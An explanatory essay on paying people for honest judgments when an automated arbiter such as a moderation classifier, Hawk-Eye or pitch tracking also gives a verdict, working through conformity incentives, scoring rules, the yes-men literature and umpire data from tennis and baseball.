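# Paying People for Honest Judgments When an Automated Arbiter Gives the Verdict

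## The setting, the terms and a running example

Many organisations now collect two answers to the same question, one from a person and one from a program. For example, a moderator and a classifier label the same post, or a line judge calls a ball out while cameras track where it landed. If the person's pay, standing or job depends on how the two answers compare, the person has a reason to think about what the program will answer as well as about the post or the ball. Economists and computer scientists study how to set payments so that people do best by reporting what they actually think, a subject they call information elicitation.

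The *requester* collects the judgments and sets the payments. The *reviewer* is the person whose judgment the requester seeks, such as an annotator, moderator, umpire or case manager. The *arbiter* is a program that also judges the item, and the requester compares its answer, the *verdict*, with the reviewer's. The program is called the arbiter because of its role in the payment, and its verdict may be wrong. The reviewer's *private signal* is what she learns from examining the item before she sees anyone else's answer.

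*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) has nearly the same participants. Workers can get a signal by thinking hard about a question, or they can use a *cheap signal*, such as a language model's answer, which requires almost no effort. The paper cites an estimate that up to 40% of workers on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat on a summarisation task. An arbiter's verdict is also a cheap signal wherever reviewers can see or reproduce it.

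### Why a requester with a program still asks people

The most obvious reason to ask people as well is to catch the program's mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes over what Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms took down or left up. The centre is an independent body certified under the European Union's Digital Services Act to hear such disputes. Euronews (2026) reported that it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. This shows that a second look can reverse many decisions, but the figure isn't an error rate for platforms, because people chose which decisions to dispute, and it doesn't measure programs alone, because platforms also use human moderators. Programs can also catch what people miss, so it helps to use both when they fail on different items. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026),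 a study of labelling text by what it reveals about the speaker, a language model found labels that human annotators had overlooked, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker complaining that a dish did not look vegetarian.

Requesters also need people to help train a program or measure how good it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines how much language models' test results depend on the wording of the prompt. It used one language model to judge whether the answers of others were correct. To check the judge, the researchers collected 10,800 labels from three undergraduates, settled disagreements by majority vote, and found strong agreement between the majority and the model. Each student received a $75 gift card for about six hours' work, so their pay didn't depend on matching the judge. If the students had copied the judge, the agreement would have been perfect but would have shown nothing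 about the judge's accuracy.

On other questions, the program has no authority of its own because the truth is a fact about people. Zhang and colleagues give preference labelling and the detection of toxic language as cases where human judgment is still the standard. They also concede that answers written with a language model's help are sometimes more accurate than unaided human ones. If a task has an objective answer and the program is better than people at every part of it, a requester may have little reason to pay reviewers.

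### Three kinds of arbiter

Some arbiters reach a verdict by measuring. In tennis, electronic line calling computes where the ball hit the court, and the Electronic Line Calling Authorisation Body's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026) sets the requirements for these systems. At the top level, Gold, a system must get every in-or-out decision right for balls landing within 100 mm of the line, with a tolerance of 5 mm. If it calls balls live, it may miss or mishandle at most one call per 12 hours of operation. Verdicts this accurate can be treated as the truth for nearly every purpose. But not every measuring system has to be this accurate. The Silver level requires only 80% correct decisions on balls within 25 mm of the line, where players are most likely to argue.

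Other arbiters, such as classifiers and language models, predict the verdict from patterns in earlier examples, and they make errors often enough to matter. According to the European Commission, the Digital Services Act requires online services to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. A single overall figure can hide a *blind spot*, a class of items on which the arbiter errs often and in one direction. A typical case would be new slang for an old slur, which a classifier passes as harmless because its earlier examples didn't include the word.

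An aggregation algorithm, by contrast, computes the verdict from the reviewers' ratings without examining the item. Community Notes, the feature of the social network X in which contributors rate notes attached to posts, uses such an algorithm. The simplest version is a majority vote. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if two of the three take their answer from the same source, that answer becomes the verdict. Reviewers can try to predict an aggregated verdict but cannot copy it, because it does not exist until they have answered.

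### The running example

A platform wants to sort posts into "violating" and "fine". It has an arbiter of the predicting kind and hires reviewers. The numbers in this example are invented, and they stay fixed so that payment rules can be compared.

- Half of the posts are violating and half are fine, among ordinary posts and blind-spot posts alike.
- A reviewer's private signal is right 80% of the time, on every sort of post.
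- On ordinary posts the arbiter is right 90% of the time, whether the post is violating or fine.
- On blind-spot posts the arbiter catches 40% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of fine posts.
- Errors are independent given the truth. Among violating posts, the reviewer is no more likely to slip on those the arbiter missed than on those it caught. The same holds for fine posts, and between one reviewer and another.

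The reviewer is therefore a weaker judge than the arbiter on ordinary posts but a better one on blind-spot posts, where the arbiter is right only 67.5% of the time (the average of 40% and 95%). If one post in ten were in the blind spot, the arbiter's overall accuracy would be about 88%, and that figure would not show the violations it was letting through.

The last assumption is the generous one, because in practice a sarcastic or ambiguous post can mislead both a person and a program, and then the reviewer's answer adds less than the example implies. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption when they treat their careful signal and their cheap signal as related only through the truth.

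When a reviewer's signal is "violating" but the verdict is "fine", the post is probably violating if it is a blind-spot post and probably fine if it is an ordinary one. Of 1,000 blind-spot posts, 500 are violating and 500 are fine. The arbiter passes 300 of the violating posts, and the reviewer's signal is "violating" on 240 of those. It also passes 475 of the fine posts, and her signal is mistakenly "violating" on 95 of those. Her signal therefore conflicts with a "fine" verdict on 335 posts, of which 240, or 71.6%, are violating. For 1,000 ordinary posts, the same count is 40 out of 130, or 30.8%.

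| Reviewer's signal | Arbiter's verdict | Chance the post is violating: ordinary | Chance the post is violating: blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| violating | violating | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| violating | fine | 30.8% | 71.6% |
| fine | violating | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| fine | fine | 2.7% | 13.6% |

These figures apply to a reviewer who knows the arbiter's error rates and can tell which class of post she is reviewing. A real reviewer may know neither, and one who cannot tell the classes apart would have to use a blend of the two columns.

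### Three things called honesty

Suppose a reviewer examines an ordinary post, sees a violation, and then learns that the verdict is "fine". She could answer "violating", "80%" or "fine", and each would be an honest answer to a different question.

"Violating" is her private signal. Zhang and colleagues define truth-telling as reporting what careful thought produced and leaving out the cheap signal, even if the worker has it. A requester who wants a second opinion alongside the verdict needs this answer. If the reviewer has already factored the verdict into her reply, combining the two counts the verdict twice.

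The reviewer's "80%" is a belief. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) describes the standard model in the setting of students grading each other's homework. A person starts with a prior probability, receives a signal and updates to a posterior probability, and an honest report states the posterior. Here the prior is 50% and the signal "violating" moves it to 80%. If the requester wants the reviewer to take the verdict into account too, the honest probability is 30.8%, so the request has to specify which information the reviewer should use.

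"Fine" is her best guess after seeing the verdict, since the post is more likely fine than not. Such answers are easy to collect but hard to interpret. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared annotators who saw a language model's suggested labels with annotators who did not. At the usual threshold, where three annotators had to choose a label, overlap with the model's labels rose by 40% or more among those who saw the suggestions. The annotators rated the suggestions as helpful. Some of the rise may be learning and some may be deference, but we can't tell how much is which from the overlap alone.

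The table shows that a best guess can be of little use to a requester who is looking for errors. On ordinary posts, it matches the verdict in all four rows, so honest reviewers who gave their best guess after seeing the verdict would just repeat it. On blind-spot posts, their best guess would differ from the verdict in only one row, where they see a violation and the arbiter does not. Probabilities preserve more of what the reviewer knows. On an ordinary post with the verdict "violating", she would state 97% or 69%, depending on what she saw herself.

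*Conformity* means moving a report toward the expected or visible verdict for some reason other than the verdict's value as evidence about the truth. None of the updating above is conformity, and the reviewer who switches to "fine" on the ordinary post is following the evidence. If she sees a violation on a blind-spot post, believes with 71.6% confidence that the post is violating, and still answers "fine" because a mismatch would cost her money, she is conforming, though the requester sees the same report in both cases.

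### Paying for a probability

A requester who asks for probabilities needs a payment that does not reward exaggeration. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines scoring rules that meet this need. A scoring rule takes the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, and returns a score. The rule is *proper* if stating one's true probabilities gives the highest expected score, and *strictly proper* if any other statement gives a lower expected score.

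The standard example is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) writes it as

score = 1 − (y − q)²

where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Let y be 1 for a violating post. A reviewer whose signal is "violating" believes p = 0.8. If she states 0.8, she scores 0.96 when the post is violating and 0.36 when it is fine, so she expects 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84. If she claims certainty she scores 1 or 0 and expects 0.80. In general the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Only the last term depends on what she states, and it vanishes when q equals p. Any misstatement costs her the square of its size.

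Two simpler payments look reasonable and fail. One pays the probability that the reviewer gave to whatever turned out to be true. *How to show a probabilistic model is better* (2015) calls it the naive scoring rule and points out that it does not reward truthful reports. The other pays a fixed amount if the answer she rated more likely is correct, which is how a requester pays for correct labels. Gneiting and Raftery classify that one as proper but not strictly proper. For the reviewer who believes 80%, the expected scores are these:

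| Stated probability | Quadratic rule | Pays the stated probability | Pays for the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Paying her according to the probability she states encourages her to claim certainty. If she is instead paid for favouring the correct answer, she has no reason to misstate which answer she favours, but any probability above 50% earns her the same amount, so the requester learns nothing reliable about her confidence.

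To turn scores into money, a requester can multiply them by any positive amount and add any fixed fee. The general form of the quadratic rule in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) leaves both constants free, and the rule stays strictly proper. But the multiplier affects whether looking at the post is worth the reviewer's effort. At 10 cents per point, the honest reviewer expects 8.4 cents, while one who never opens the post and states 50% gets 7.5 cents for certain. Looking therefore earns her an expected 0.9 cents more, and if she values the time and effort at more than that, she does better not to look. A larger fixed fee would not change this, because she collects it either way.

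The guarantee also assumes that reviewers care only about the expected payment. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) notes that proper rules typically fail to draw out accurate probabilities from people who dislike risk. Under the quadratic rule, these people state probabilities closer to 50%, where the payment is the same whatever the outcome. For example, a reviewer who values each payment at its square root does best by stating about 74% when she believes 80%.

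The larger difficulty is obtaining y, because the quadratic rule depends on whether the post really was violating, and a moderation platform seldom knows that. *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (2021) distinguishes elicitation with verification, which uses proper scoring rules, from elicitation without verification, known as peer prediction, which bases payments on how reviewers' reports relate to one another. A requester with an arbiter can more conveniently use the arbiter's verdict as y. The rule is then still strictly proper, but it elicits the probability that the arbiter will flag the post.

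## Working out what a payment for agreement rewards

We can work out what a payment for agreeing with the arbiter rewards by calculating, for each private signal the reviewer could have, how likely the verdict is to match each possible answer. If she cares only about the money, she will give the answer most likely to match. The payment rewards honesty only if that is also the answer her signal supports.

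Suppose the platform pays 10 cents whenever the reviewer's label matches a verdict that she cannot see. She examines an ordinary post and sees a violation. The verdict can also be "violating" for two reasons. Either she is right (80%) and the arbiter catches the violation (90%), or she is wrong (20%) and the arbiter makes the same mistake (10%). The chance of a match is therefore

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

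The label "fine" would match only 26% of the time, so an honest label earns more. On a blind-spot post, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33.

| Post | Reviewer's signal | Chance that "violating" matches | Chance that "fine" matches | Label that pays best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | violating | 74% | 26% | violating |
| ordinary | fine | 26% | 74% | fine |
| blind spot | violating | 33% | 67% | fine |
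| blind spot | fine | 12% | 88% | fine |

In the third row, the reviewer is 80% sure that the post is violating, but answering "violating" earns her an expected 3.3 cents and answering "fine" earns 6.7, so she answers "fine". Being a better judge would not change her answer, because even if she were certain of the violation, there would be only a 40% chance that the arbiter would flag it.

More generally, let p be the probability she gives to a violation, a the share of violations that the arbiter catches, and b the smaller share of fine posts that it wrongly flags. "Violating" is the better-paid label only if

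p > (0.5 − b) / (a − b)

On ordinary posts the right-hand side is 50%, so she does best by naming whichever label she thinks more likely. An arbiter that caught 60% of violations and wrongly flagged 5% of fine posts would raise the threshold to about 82%. Although that arbiter would catch most violations, a reviewer who is 80% sure a post is a violation would expect to earn more by calling it fine than by giving her honest judgment.

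The payment also affects whether she looks. On ordinary posts she matches half the time by guessing and 74% of the time by looking, so looking earns her an extra 2.4 cents on average. On blind-spot posts looking earns her nothing extra, because she would answer "fine" whatever she saw.

These figures assume that she can recognise a blind-spot post. If she can't, and one post in ten is in the blind spot, her honest "violating" matches the arbiter's verdict 69.9% of the time and she has no reason to change it. She would switch only if she thought a post had more than about a 59% chance of being in the blind spot. A new reviewer may therefore report honestly until she learns from her pay statements which posts come back as mismatches, so the reviewers who know the arbiter's errors best have the strongest reason to hide them.

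If she can see the verdict before answering, she can copy it and earn the full 10 cents every time without opening the post. The same is true if she can run the arbiter herself.

Asking for a probability and scoring it against the verdict with the quadratic rule doesn't remove the problem. When she sees a violation, she would state 74% on an ordinary post and 33% on a blind-spot post. If the verdict is visible, she would state 0% or 100% instead. Without seeing the verdict, she would state 12% on a blind-spot post that looked fine to her. Because this differs from 33%, a requester who knew the arbiter's error rates could correct for them and recover her signal. Labels wouldn't allow this, because she would label a blind-spot post "fine" whether or not she saw a violation.

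A reviewer's standing can work in the same way as her pay. Ottaviani and Sorensen (2006), in *Reputational Cheap Talk*, model an expert who cares about her reputation with an evaluator. He receives her report, later observes the truth and revises his opinion of her ability. Suppose a manager does this but uses the verdict in place of the truth. He starts out thinking that a reviewer is equally likely to be careful (right 80% of the time) or careless (right half the time). If her answer matches the verdict, his probability that she is careful rises to 62%, and if it doesn't, that probability falls to 29%. When she sees a violation on a blind-spot post, the probability averages 39% if she answers "violating" and 51% if she answers "fine".

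### Prendergast's "yes men"

Economists studied this problem with a human boss in the arbiter's place. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, asked why workers conform to their supervisor's opinion in firms that use subjective performance evaluation. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the basic model. A boss wants to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can work to estimate it, and the harder she works, the less noisy her estimate is. The boss has his own, noisier estimate. Nobody will ever learn anything else about the number, so the boss can reward her only for how close her estimate is to his.

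A problem arises when the employee can also learn about the boss's estimate. Spending time on this can pay her well, but that time is wasted for a boss who wants a good estimate of the number.

Prendergast shows that the desire to conform follows from the firm's need to make the employee work, even if the boss isn't vain and the employee isn't servile. A fixed wage would remove her reason to shade her report, but also her reason to work for a good estimate. He shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. The inefficiency remains even when workers are indifferent to risk, so it is separate from the familiar objection that performance pay exposes cautious people to luck. He also finds that conformity is likely to make decision-making more centralised, which makes sense if employees' reports carry less information.

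### How far a hint moves the report

A small numerical case shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a reviewer estimates the cost of repairing a damaged car and her pay falls with the squared distance between her figure and the arbiter's. Before she looks, every cost is equally likely (a flat prior). Three independent errors then come in, each with an average of zero and a variance, or average squared size, of 1:

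- Her own signal is the true cost plus an error.
- The arbiter's estimate is the true cost plus an error.
- She also has a hint, which is the arbiter's estimate plus a further error. It might come from the arbiter's figure for a similar car.

The best estimate from independent sources weights each by the inverse of its variance. As evidence about the true cost, her signal has variance 1 and the hint has variance 2, because the hint contains the arbiter's error as well as its own. Her best estimate of the true cost therefore weights signal and hint 2 to 1. The variances are reversed for the arbiter's figure, so her best forecast of it weights signal and hint 1 to 2. If her signal is 10 and the hint is 7, in hundreds of dollars, she believes the repair will cost 9 but does best to report 8.

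The requester will usually combine her report with the arbiter's estimate, which has an average squared error of 1 on its own. The last column below assumes that the requester knows the weights behind her report and combines the two figures in the best possible way.

| What she reports | Squared error against the truth | Squared distance from the arbiter | Squared error once combined with the arbiter's estimate |
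|---|---|---|---|
| Her own signal | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Best estimate of the truth | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Best forecast of the arbiter | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| The hint alone | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If she reported her own signal, the requester's error would fall by half. The report that earns her the most reduces it by only a sixth, so the requester loses two-thirds of the benefit of asking her. A requester who mistook that report for an honest one would do even worse.

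The hint also weakens the reward for care. Suppose she could halve the variance of her own signal by looking longer. Without a hint, this would reduce her squared distance from the arbiter from 2 to 1.5. With the hint, it would fall only from 0.67 to 0.60, so the same work would earn her less than a seventh as much. As the hint becomes more exact, the reward for care approaches zero.

Raising the payment does not help much. If she cares only about money, the 1-to-2 weights stay the same at any rate of pay, and a higher rate gives her more reason to look for better hints as well as to examine the car. If she also cares about being right, a lower rate would bring her closer to her honest estimate. For example, she would weight signal and hint equally if she minded a squared error against the truth as much as the same squared distance from the arbiter.

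So it seems a boss should hide his opinion until the last moment, but Overcoming Bias points out that the bosses of real yes-men typically do the opposite. One explanation the post offers is that these bosses have their own bosses, who judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. A team that has to demonstrate that its classifier agrees with human reviewers would have a similar motive to show the reviewers its verdicts.

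### A contract meant to remove the conflict

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that the firm can get both effort and truthful reports from the worker with an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract. The firm then does as well as if it could observe her effort and information directly, an outcome known as the first best.

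In the repair example, a simple contract can serve the same aim. The requester asks the reviewer for both her own signal and her hint, then computes the forecast himself with the 1-to-2 weights. He pays her more the closer this forecast comes to the arbiter's estimate. If she reports 10 and 7, the formula gives 8, the forecast she would have chosen. She gains nothing by changing either number, she still benefits from looking carefully, and the requester learns her signal of 10. Part of the conflict therefore came from asking her to combine the two numbers into a single figure.

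This contract works only if the requester knows how accurate the hint is. Suppose the hint's error has a variance of 0.5, but the requester believes it is 1. The reviewer's best forecast of the arbiter's verdict is now 7.6, but the formula would still produce 8 from her honest numbers. She can bring it down to 7.6 by leaving the hint at 7 and reporting her own signal as 8.8, so she again has a reason to shade her report. The requester would need to know this variance for each reviewer, and a reviewer with good hints has little reason to tell him.

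Even with the right weights, the payment gives her no reason to tell the truth. Reporting 8 and 8 pays as much as reporting 10 and 7, because both pairs give the same forecast. In this example, no other payment based on her reports and the arbiter's estimate can solve the problem. Her expectation of the arbiter's estimate depends only on the weighted sum of her signal and her hint, so two reviewers with different signals but the same sum have the same expected payment from any pair of reports. If the platform forbids reviewers to look up the arbiter's figures, reporting the second number honestly also means admitting that she broke the rule, which she can avoid without reducing her payment.

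If she can see the verdict, the contract fails completely. The hint is then exact, so the correct weight on her own signal is zero and she has no reason to look at the car.

Theory gives some reason to expect such contracts to be difficult in practice. Glover observes in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* that even simple models of an employer and an agent can produce complicated optimal contracts, and looks for theories that better explain the arrangements organisations use. MacLeod and Tan compare contracts in which the employer reveals its information first with "sales contracts", in which the agent does. They find that sales contracts for experts such as physicians are significantly more complex to design. A platform that hides its verdict until the reviewer has answered is in the same position as an employer using a sales contract.

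### When a wrong override costs more than a wrong agreement

Some employers penalise reviewers for mistakes rather than for disagreeing with the arbiter, but set a larger penalty for mistakes made by overriding it. Suppose a wrong agreement costs a reviewer $1 and a wrong override costs her $3. If she believes with probability q that the arbiter is wrong, she expects to lose q dollars by agreeing and 3(1 − q) dollars by overriding, so overriding is cheaper only if q is above 75%. More generally, if a wrong override costs L times as much as a wrong agreement, the threshold is L/(L + 1).

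When the reviewer sees a violation on a blind-spot post and the verdict is "fine", she is 71.6% sure that the arbiter is wrong. She overrides the verdict if the penalties are equal, but lets it stand if they are three to one. She would not have overridden on any other combination of signal and verdict, so she now approves every verdict. On 1,000 blind-spot posts, her overrides would have corrected 240 wrong verdicts and reversed 95 right ones, raising the share of correct decisions from 67.5% to 82%. Any ratio above about 2.5 to 1 loses that improvement.

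McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build a general model of this behaviour. A decision-maker, such as a judge, sees an algorithm's recommendation, has some information of her own, and chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing him. She and her employer assign the same losses to mistakes, except that she bears an extra loss for a mistake she makes against the recommendation. If she releases a defendant who then commits a crime, she is in more trouble if the algorithm recommended jail than if it recommended release. A loss of 1 for either kind of mistake and an extra loss of 2 give the 75% threshold.

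In this model, a recommendation improves decisions by giving the decision-maker information, but it also worsens them by making her demand more certainty before going against it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra loss never makes people follow the recommendation less and never improves decisions from the employer's point of view. As the extra loss grows without limit, people go against the recommendation only when they are certain of the answer. The effect is larger for harder decisions, because someone who is certain of the answer isn't worried about making a mistake.

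The paper also shows that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. The blind-spot posts show how this harm can arise. A reviewer deciding alone is right 80% of the time, but one who sees the verdict and faces three-to-one penalties is right 67.5% of the time. A recommendation doesn't always do harm, though. In the paper's first example, the person and the algorithm each hold one of two numbers that together settle the outcome. When the algorithm recommends safety, the decision-maker errs in 12.5% of cases with no extra penalty and 15.6% with the same three-to-one penalties. She would err in 25% of those cases without any recommendation.

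The paper gives institutional reasons for the extra loss. A doctor who departs from accepted practice and harms a patient may face a malpractice suit, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the screening algorithm approved the candidate. These pressures often fall more heavily on one kind of error than the other. A judge who needlessly jails someone, for example, may face no scrutiny when nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved if released. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the extra loss from prospect theory, in which people weigh losses from a reference point more heavily than gains. They treat the recommended action as the reference point. These arguments support the existence of the extra loss but don't measure its size in any workplace. The paper does cite a study of bail decisions, Albright (2023), which found that recommendations change how judges weigh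 risks.

The paper's remedies include giving the distorting recommendation less often and adding a "don't know" option that carries no extra loss. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, with this option, the employer can always do at least as well as the person alone or the algorithm alone. On blind-spot posts, withholding the verdict would restore accuracy to the reviewer's own 80%. But their rule withholds a recommendation when the algorithm's estimated risk is intermediate, and assumes that these estimates are correct. A classifier whose training examples lacked a new slur may give a post containing it a low risk score, so the platform would still show the reviewer a confident "fine".

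In their model, a correct override costs the reviewer nothing. A bonus for agreement is harsher because she loses it by overriding even when she is right. Suppose she pays 10 cents for a mistake and earns 5 cents for matching the arbiter's verdict. If q is the probability she gives to the arbiter being wrong, agreeing costs her 10q − 5 cents on average and overriding costs 10(1 − q) cents, so again she overrides only if she is more than 75% sure that the arbiter is wrong. With a 10-cent bonus, she would never override, however sure she was.

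### When paying for agreement does elicit honesty

A reviewer paid by squared distance for a numerical estimate expects to earn the most by reporting honestly if nothing she knows helps her predict the arbiter's error. In the repair example without the hint, a reviewer whose signal is 10 estimates the cost at 10 and expects the arbiter's figure to be 10, so she reports 10. The hint of 7 changes this because it suggests that the arbiter's figure is below the true cost. Likewise, if she learns that the arbiter underestimates repairs by 2 on average, she takes 2 off her report.

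The arbiter can be less accurate when reviewers give labels. With two labels and a hidden verdict, each signal only has to make the matching verdict more likely than not. An arbiter that was right just 60% of the time on violating and fine posts alike would meet this condition, since an honest label would match its verdict 56% of the time. But looking at the post would improve the reviewer's chance of a match by only 6 percentage points, compared with 24 for the ordinary arbiter. To make looking worth the same 2.4 cents, the platform would have to pay 40 cents per match instead of 10. The payment needed grows without limit as the arbiter's accuracy approaches 50%.

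The condition can also fail because violations are rare. Suppose only 5% of ordinary posts are violating and the rest of the example stays the same. In 1,000 posts, the reviewer sees a violation in 40 of the 50 violating posts and, mistakenly, in 190 of the 950 fine ones. The arbiter flags only 55 of these 230 posts, or 24%, so she does best to answer "fine" every time. A perfect arbiter wouldn't solve this, because only 40 of the 230 posts are violating. Payment for agreement can at most get the reviewer to report her best guess, which may be "fine" whatever she sees when violations are rare.

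The verdict must also stay hidden, and she must have no other clue to it, such as the arbiter's past verdicts on similar posts. If those conditions hold and the arbiter is nearly always right, as a Gold-level line-calling system has to be, paying for agreement is almost the same as paying for correct answers.

The platform has to check these conditions separately for each class of post, which it can do only for classes it knows about and has some trusted answers for. It can't detect a class it has missed from the agreement rate. In the running example, an honest reviewer matches the arbiter on 60.5% of blind-spot posts, while one who answers "fine" without looking matches it on 77.5%.

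## Tennis and baseball umpires overruled by a tracking system

Tennis and baseball umpires work in nearly the conditions under which rewarding people for agreeing with an automated arbiter gets them to report honestly. They make their call before they see the tracking system's verdict, and the verdict is almost always right. Their calls still changed in both sports once the system could overrule them, most clearly in which call they favored when it was close.

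### Hawk-Eye review in tennis

Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct a tennis ball's path and compute where it bounced, with an average error of 3.6 mm. In 2006, top men's tournaments on surfaces other than clay began letting players challenge a line call. If Hawk-Eye's result differed from the umpire's call, it replaced the call. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, compare umpires' calls before and after this change. This is possible because Hawk-Eye recorded some tournaments for broadcasters before players could challenge. Their data cover about 474,000 bounces in 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 without review and 589 with it.

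The recordings show where each ball landed but not what the umpire called, so the researchers inferred the calls from what happened next. For example, if a player hit a ball out and still won the point, the umpire must have called it in. Where a challenge had reversed a call, they used the tournament's challenge records to recover the original. They checked video of 144 challenges and found that they had matched 136 to the right point.

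Among balls landing within 100 mm of the line, umpires' mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or about 8%, after adjustment for the ball's speed, the score, the round and similar differences. Earlier versions of the paper reported that umpires had become more accurate overall, but in the latest version, from November 2026, the adjusted fall isn't statistically significant.

The evidence for a change in the kind of mistake umpires made is stronger. Before review was introduced, umpires wrongly called "in" about 25% of balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, and under review that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. The mistake rate fell by 4.1 points on balls up to 20 mm inside the line and by 7.7 points on those 20 to 40 mm inside. Across all balls within 20 mm of the line, the share called "in" rose from 42.8% to 49.0%.

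Nearly all the matches without review came earlier than those with it, so something other than review may have changed in between. A leading official told the researchers that the pool of umpires, their training and their instructions had stayed the same. When the researchers kept only tournaments observed both with and without review, the difference between the changes outside and inside the line shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer statistically significant.

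Umpires' new tendency to call close balls in may also have offset an older tendency to call them out. Research on vision has found that people see a moving object as slightly further along its path than it is, which would make umpires call too many close balls out. If balls within 20 mm of the line landed in and out equally often, the paper's figures imply that umpires used to miscall about 39% of the balls that landed in and 25% of those that landed out. Under review, those rates were roughly 35% and 34%. The two error rates moved closer together, but umpires made more mistakes on these balls in total.

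Close serves account for much of that increase. In the February 2025 version, the mistake rate on serves landing within 20 mm of the line rose by 7.3 percentage points, or 22.9%. On other shots that close, it fell by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Between 20 and 100 mm from the line, umpires made fewer mistakes on both serves and other shots. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, suggests in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) that umpires were already watching serves closely because they know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land. They may therefore have had little room to become more accurate on the closest serves, but they could still change whether they favored calling the ball in or out.

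### Why being overruled changes which mistakes umpires make

Umpires who dislike being overruled can watch more closely, which makes them less likely either to call an in ball out or to call an out ball in. They can also change how sure they need to be before calling a ball out, which reduces one of these mistakes but increases the other. If umpires disliked being corrected for both mistakes equally, they would have no reason to change that threshold.

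In tennis, a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct than a wrong "in" call. Correcting an "in" call ends the point. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, often in front of angry players and spectators.

The 2025 version of the paper models this. A correct call is worth 1 to the umpire, and a mistake that nobody challenges is worth 0. When Hawk-Eye overrules a mistake, the umpire gets 1 because the right answer prevails, minus a penalty for the public correction. Almog and colleagues estimated the penalty as 1.374 for a wrong "out" call and 0.903 for a wrong "in" call. A corrected "out" call is therefore worth −0.374, less than an unchallenged mistake, while a corrected "in" call is worth about the same as an unchallenged one. They summarise this as umpires caring 37% more about wrong "out"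 calls under review.

Players challenge only some mistakes. The model puts the chance of a challenge at 44.9% for a wrong "out" call and 41.5% for a wrong "in" call, so on average the two mistakes are worth −0.168 and 0.040. If p is the probability that the ball was in, the umpire does better to call it in when

p + 0.040(1 − p) > (1 − p) − 0.168p

With review, an umpire would call a ball in whenever they think the probability that it was in is above about 45%. Without review, the threshold is 50%. An umpire who thinks a ball was 53% likely to be out, and so 47% likely to be in, would therefore call it out without review but in with review.

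The 37% figure is weakly supported. The latest version of the paper drops the model behind it and reports that challenges corrected only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, less than half the rate the model had assumed. It also says the data can't separate embarrassment from other explanations, such as learning or pressure from supervisors. But the new figures do count against the explanation that umpires only wanted fewer corrections. Challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls, so umpires with only that aim would have leaned toward "out".

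Calls within a match also fit the idea that wrong "out" calls were more painful than wrong "in" calls. After Hawk-Eye corrected a call, umpires became less likely to repeat that mistake. Their calls on close balls shifted by 8.9 points more for each corrected "out" call than for each corrected "in" call. This evidence is only suggestive because players chose which calls to challenge.

The men's tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires in those years, so the lean appeared without any formal reward for agreeing with the system. Martin told Kellogg Insight that final decisions were much better with review because Hawk-Eye corrected many of the umpires' mistakes. A tournament that needs only the final decision can tolerate the lean, but anyone using the original calls as evidence of what umpires saw would have to allow for it.

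### How baseball grades its umpires

In baseball, when a batter lets a pitch go by, the home-plate umpire calls it a "strike" if it passed through the strike zone, an invisible area above home plate, and a "ball" if it didn't. Major League Baseball has long checked these calls. SABR's *Umpire Analytics* traces the first well-known direct evaluation to Sandy Alderson, a league executive who asked team officials to chart pitches by hand. He also told umpires to enforce a zone slightly different from the rulebook's.

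The league later graded umpires against camera tracking, forgiving mistakes within a buffer around the edge of the strike zone. In 2025 it shrank the buffer. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports that umpires then called a record 92.83% of pitches correctly, but that pitchers and catchers complained of a smaller strike zone. Umpires had become more accurate on pitches outside the zone, especially just above it, while their accuracy inside the zone had fallen by 1.7 points.

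Umpires who call "ball" when unsure can improve their overall accuracy score while missing more strikes. Umpires make 68% of their calls on pitches outside the zone, so a 1.7-point drop in accuracy inside it lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.5 points. A gain of 0.8 points outside the zone offsets that.

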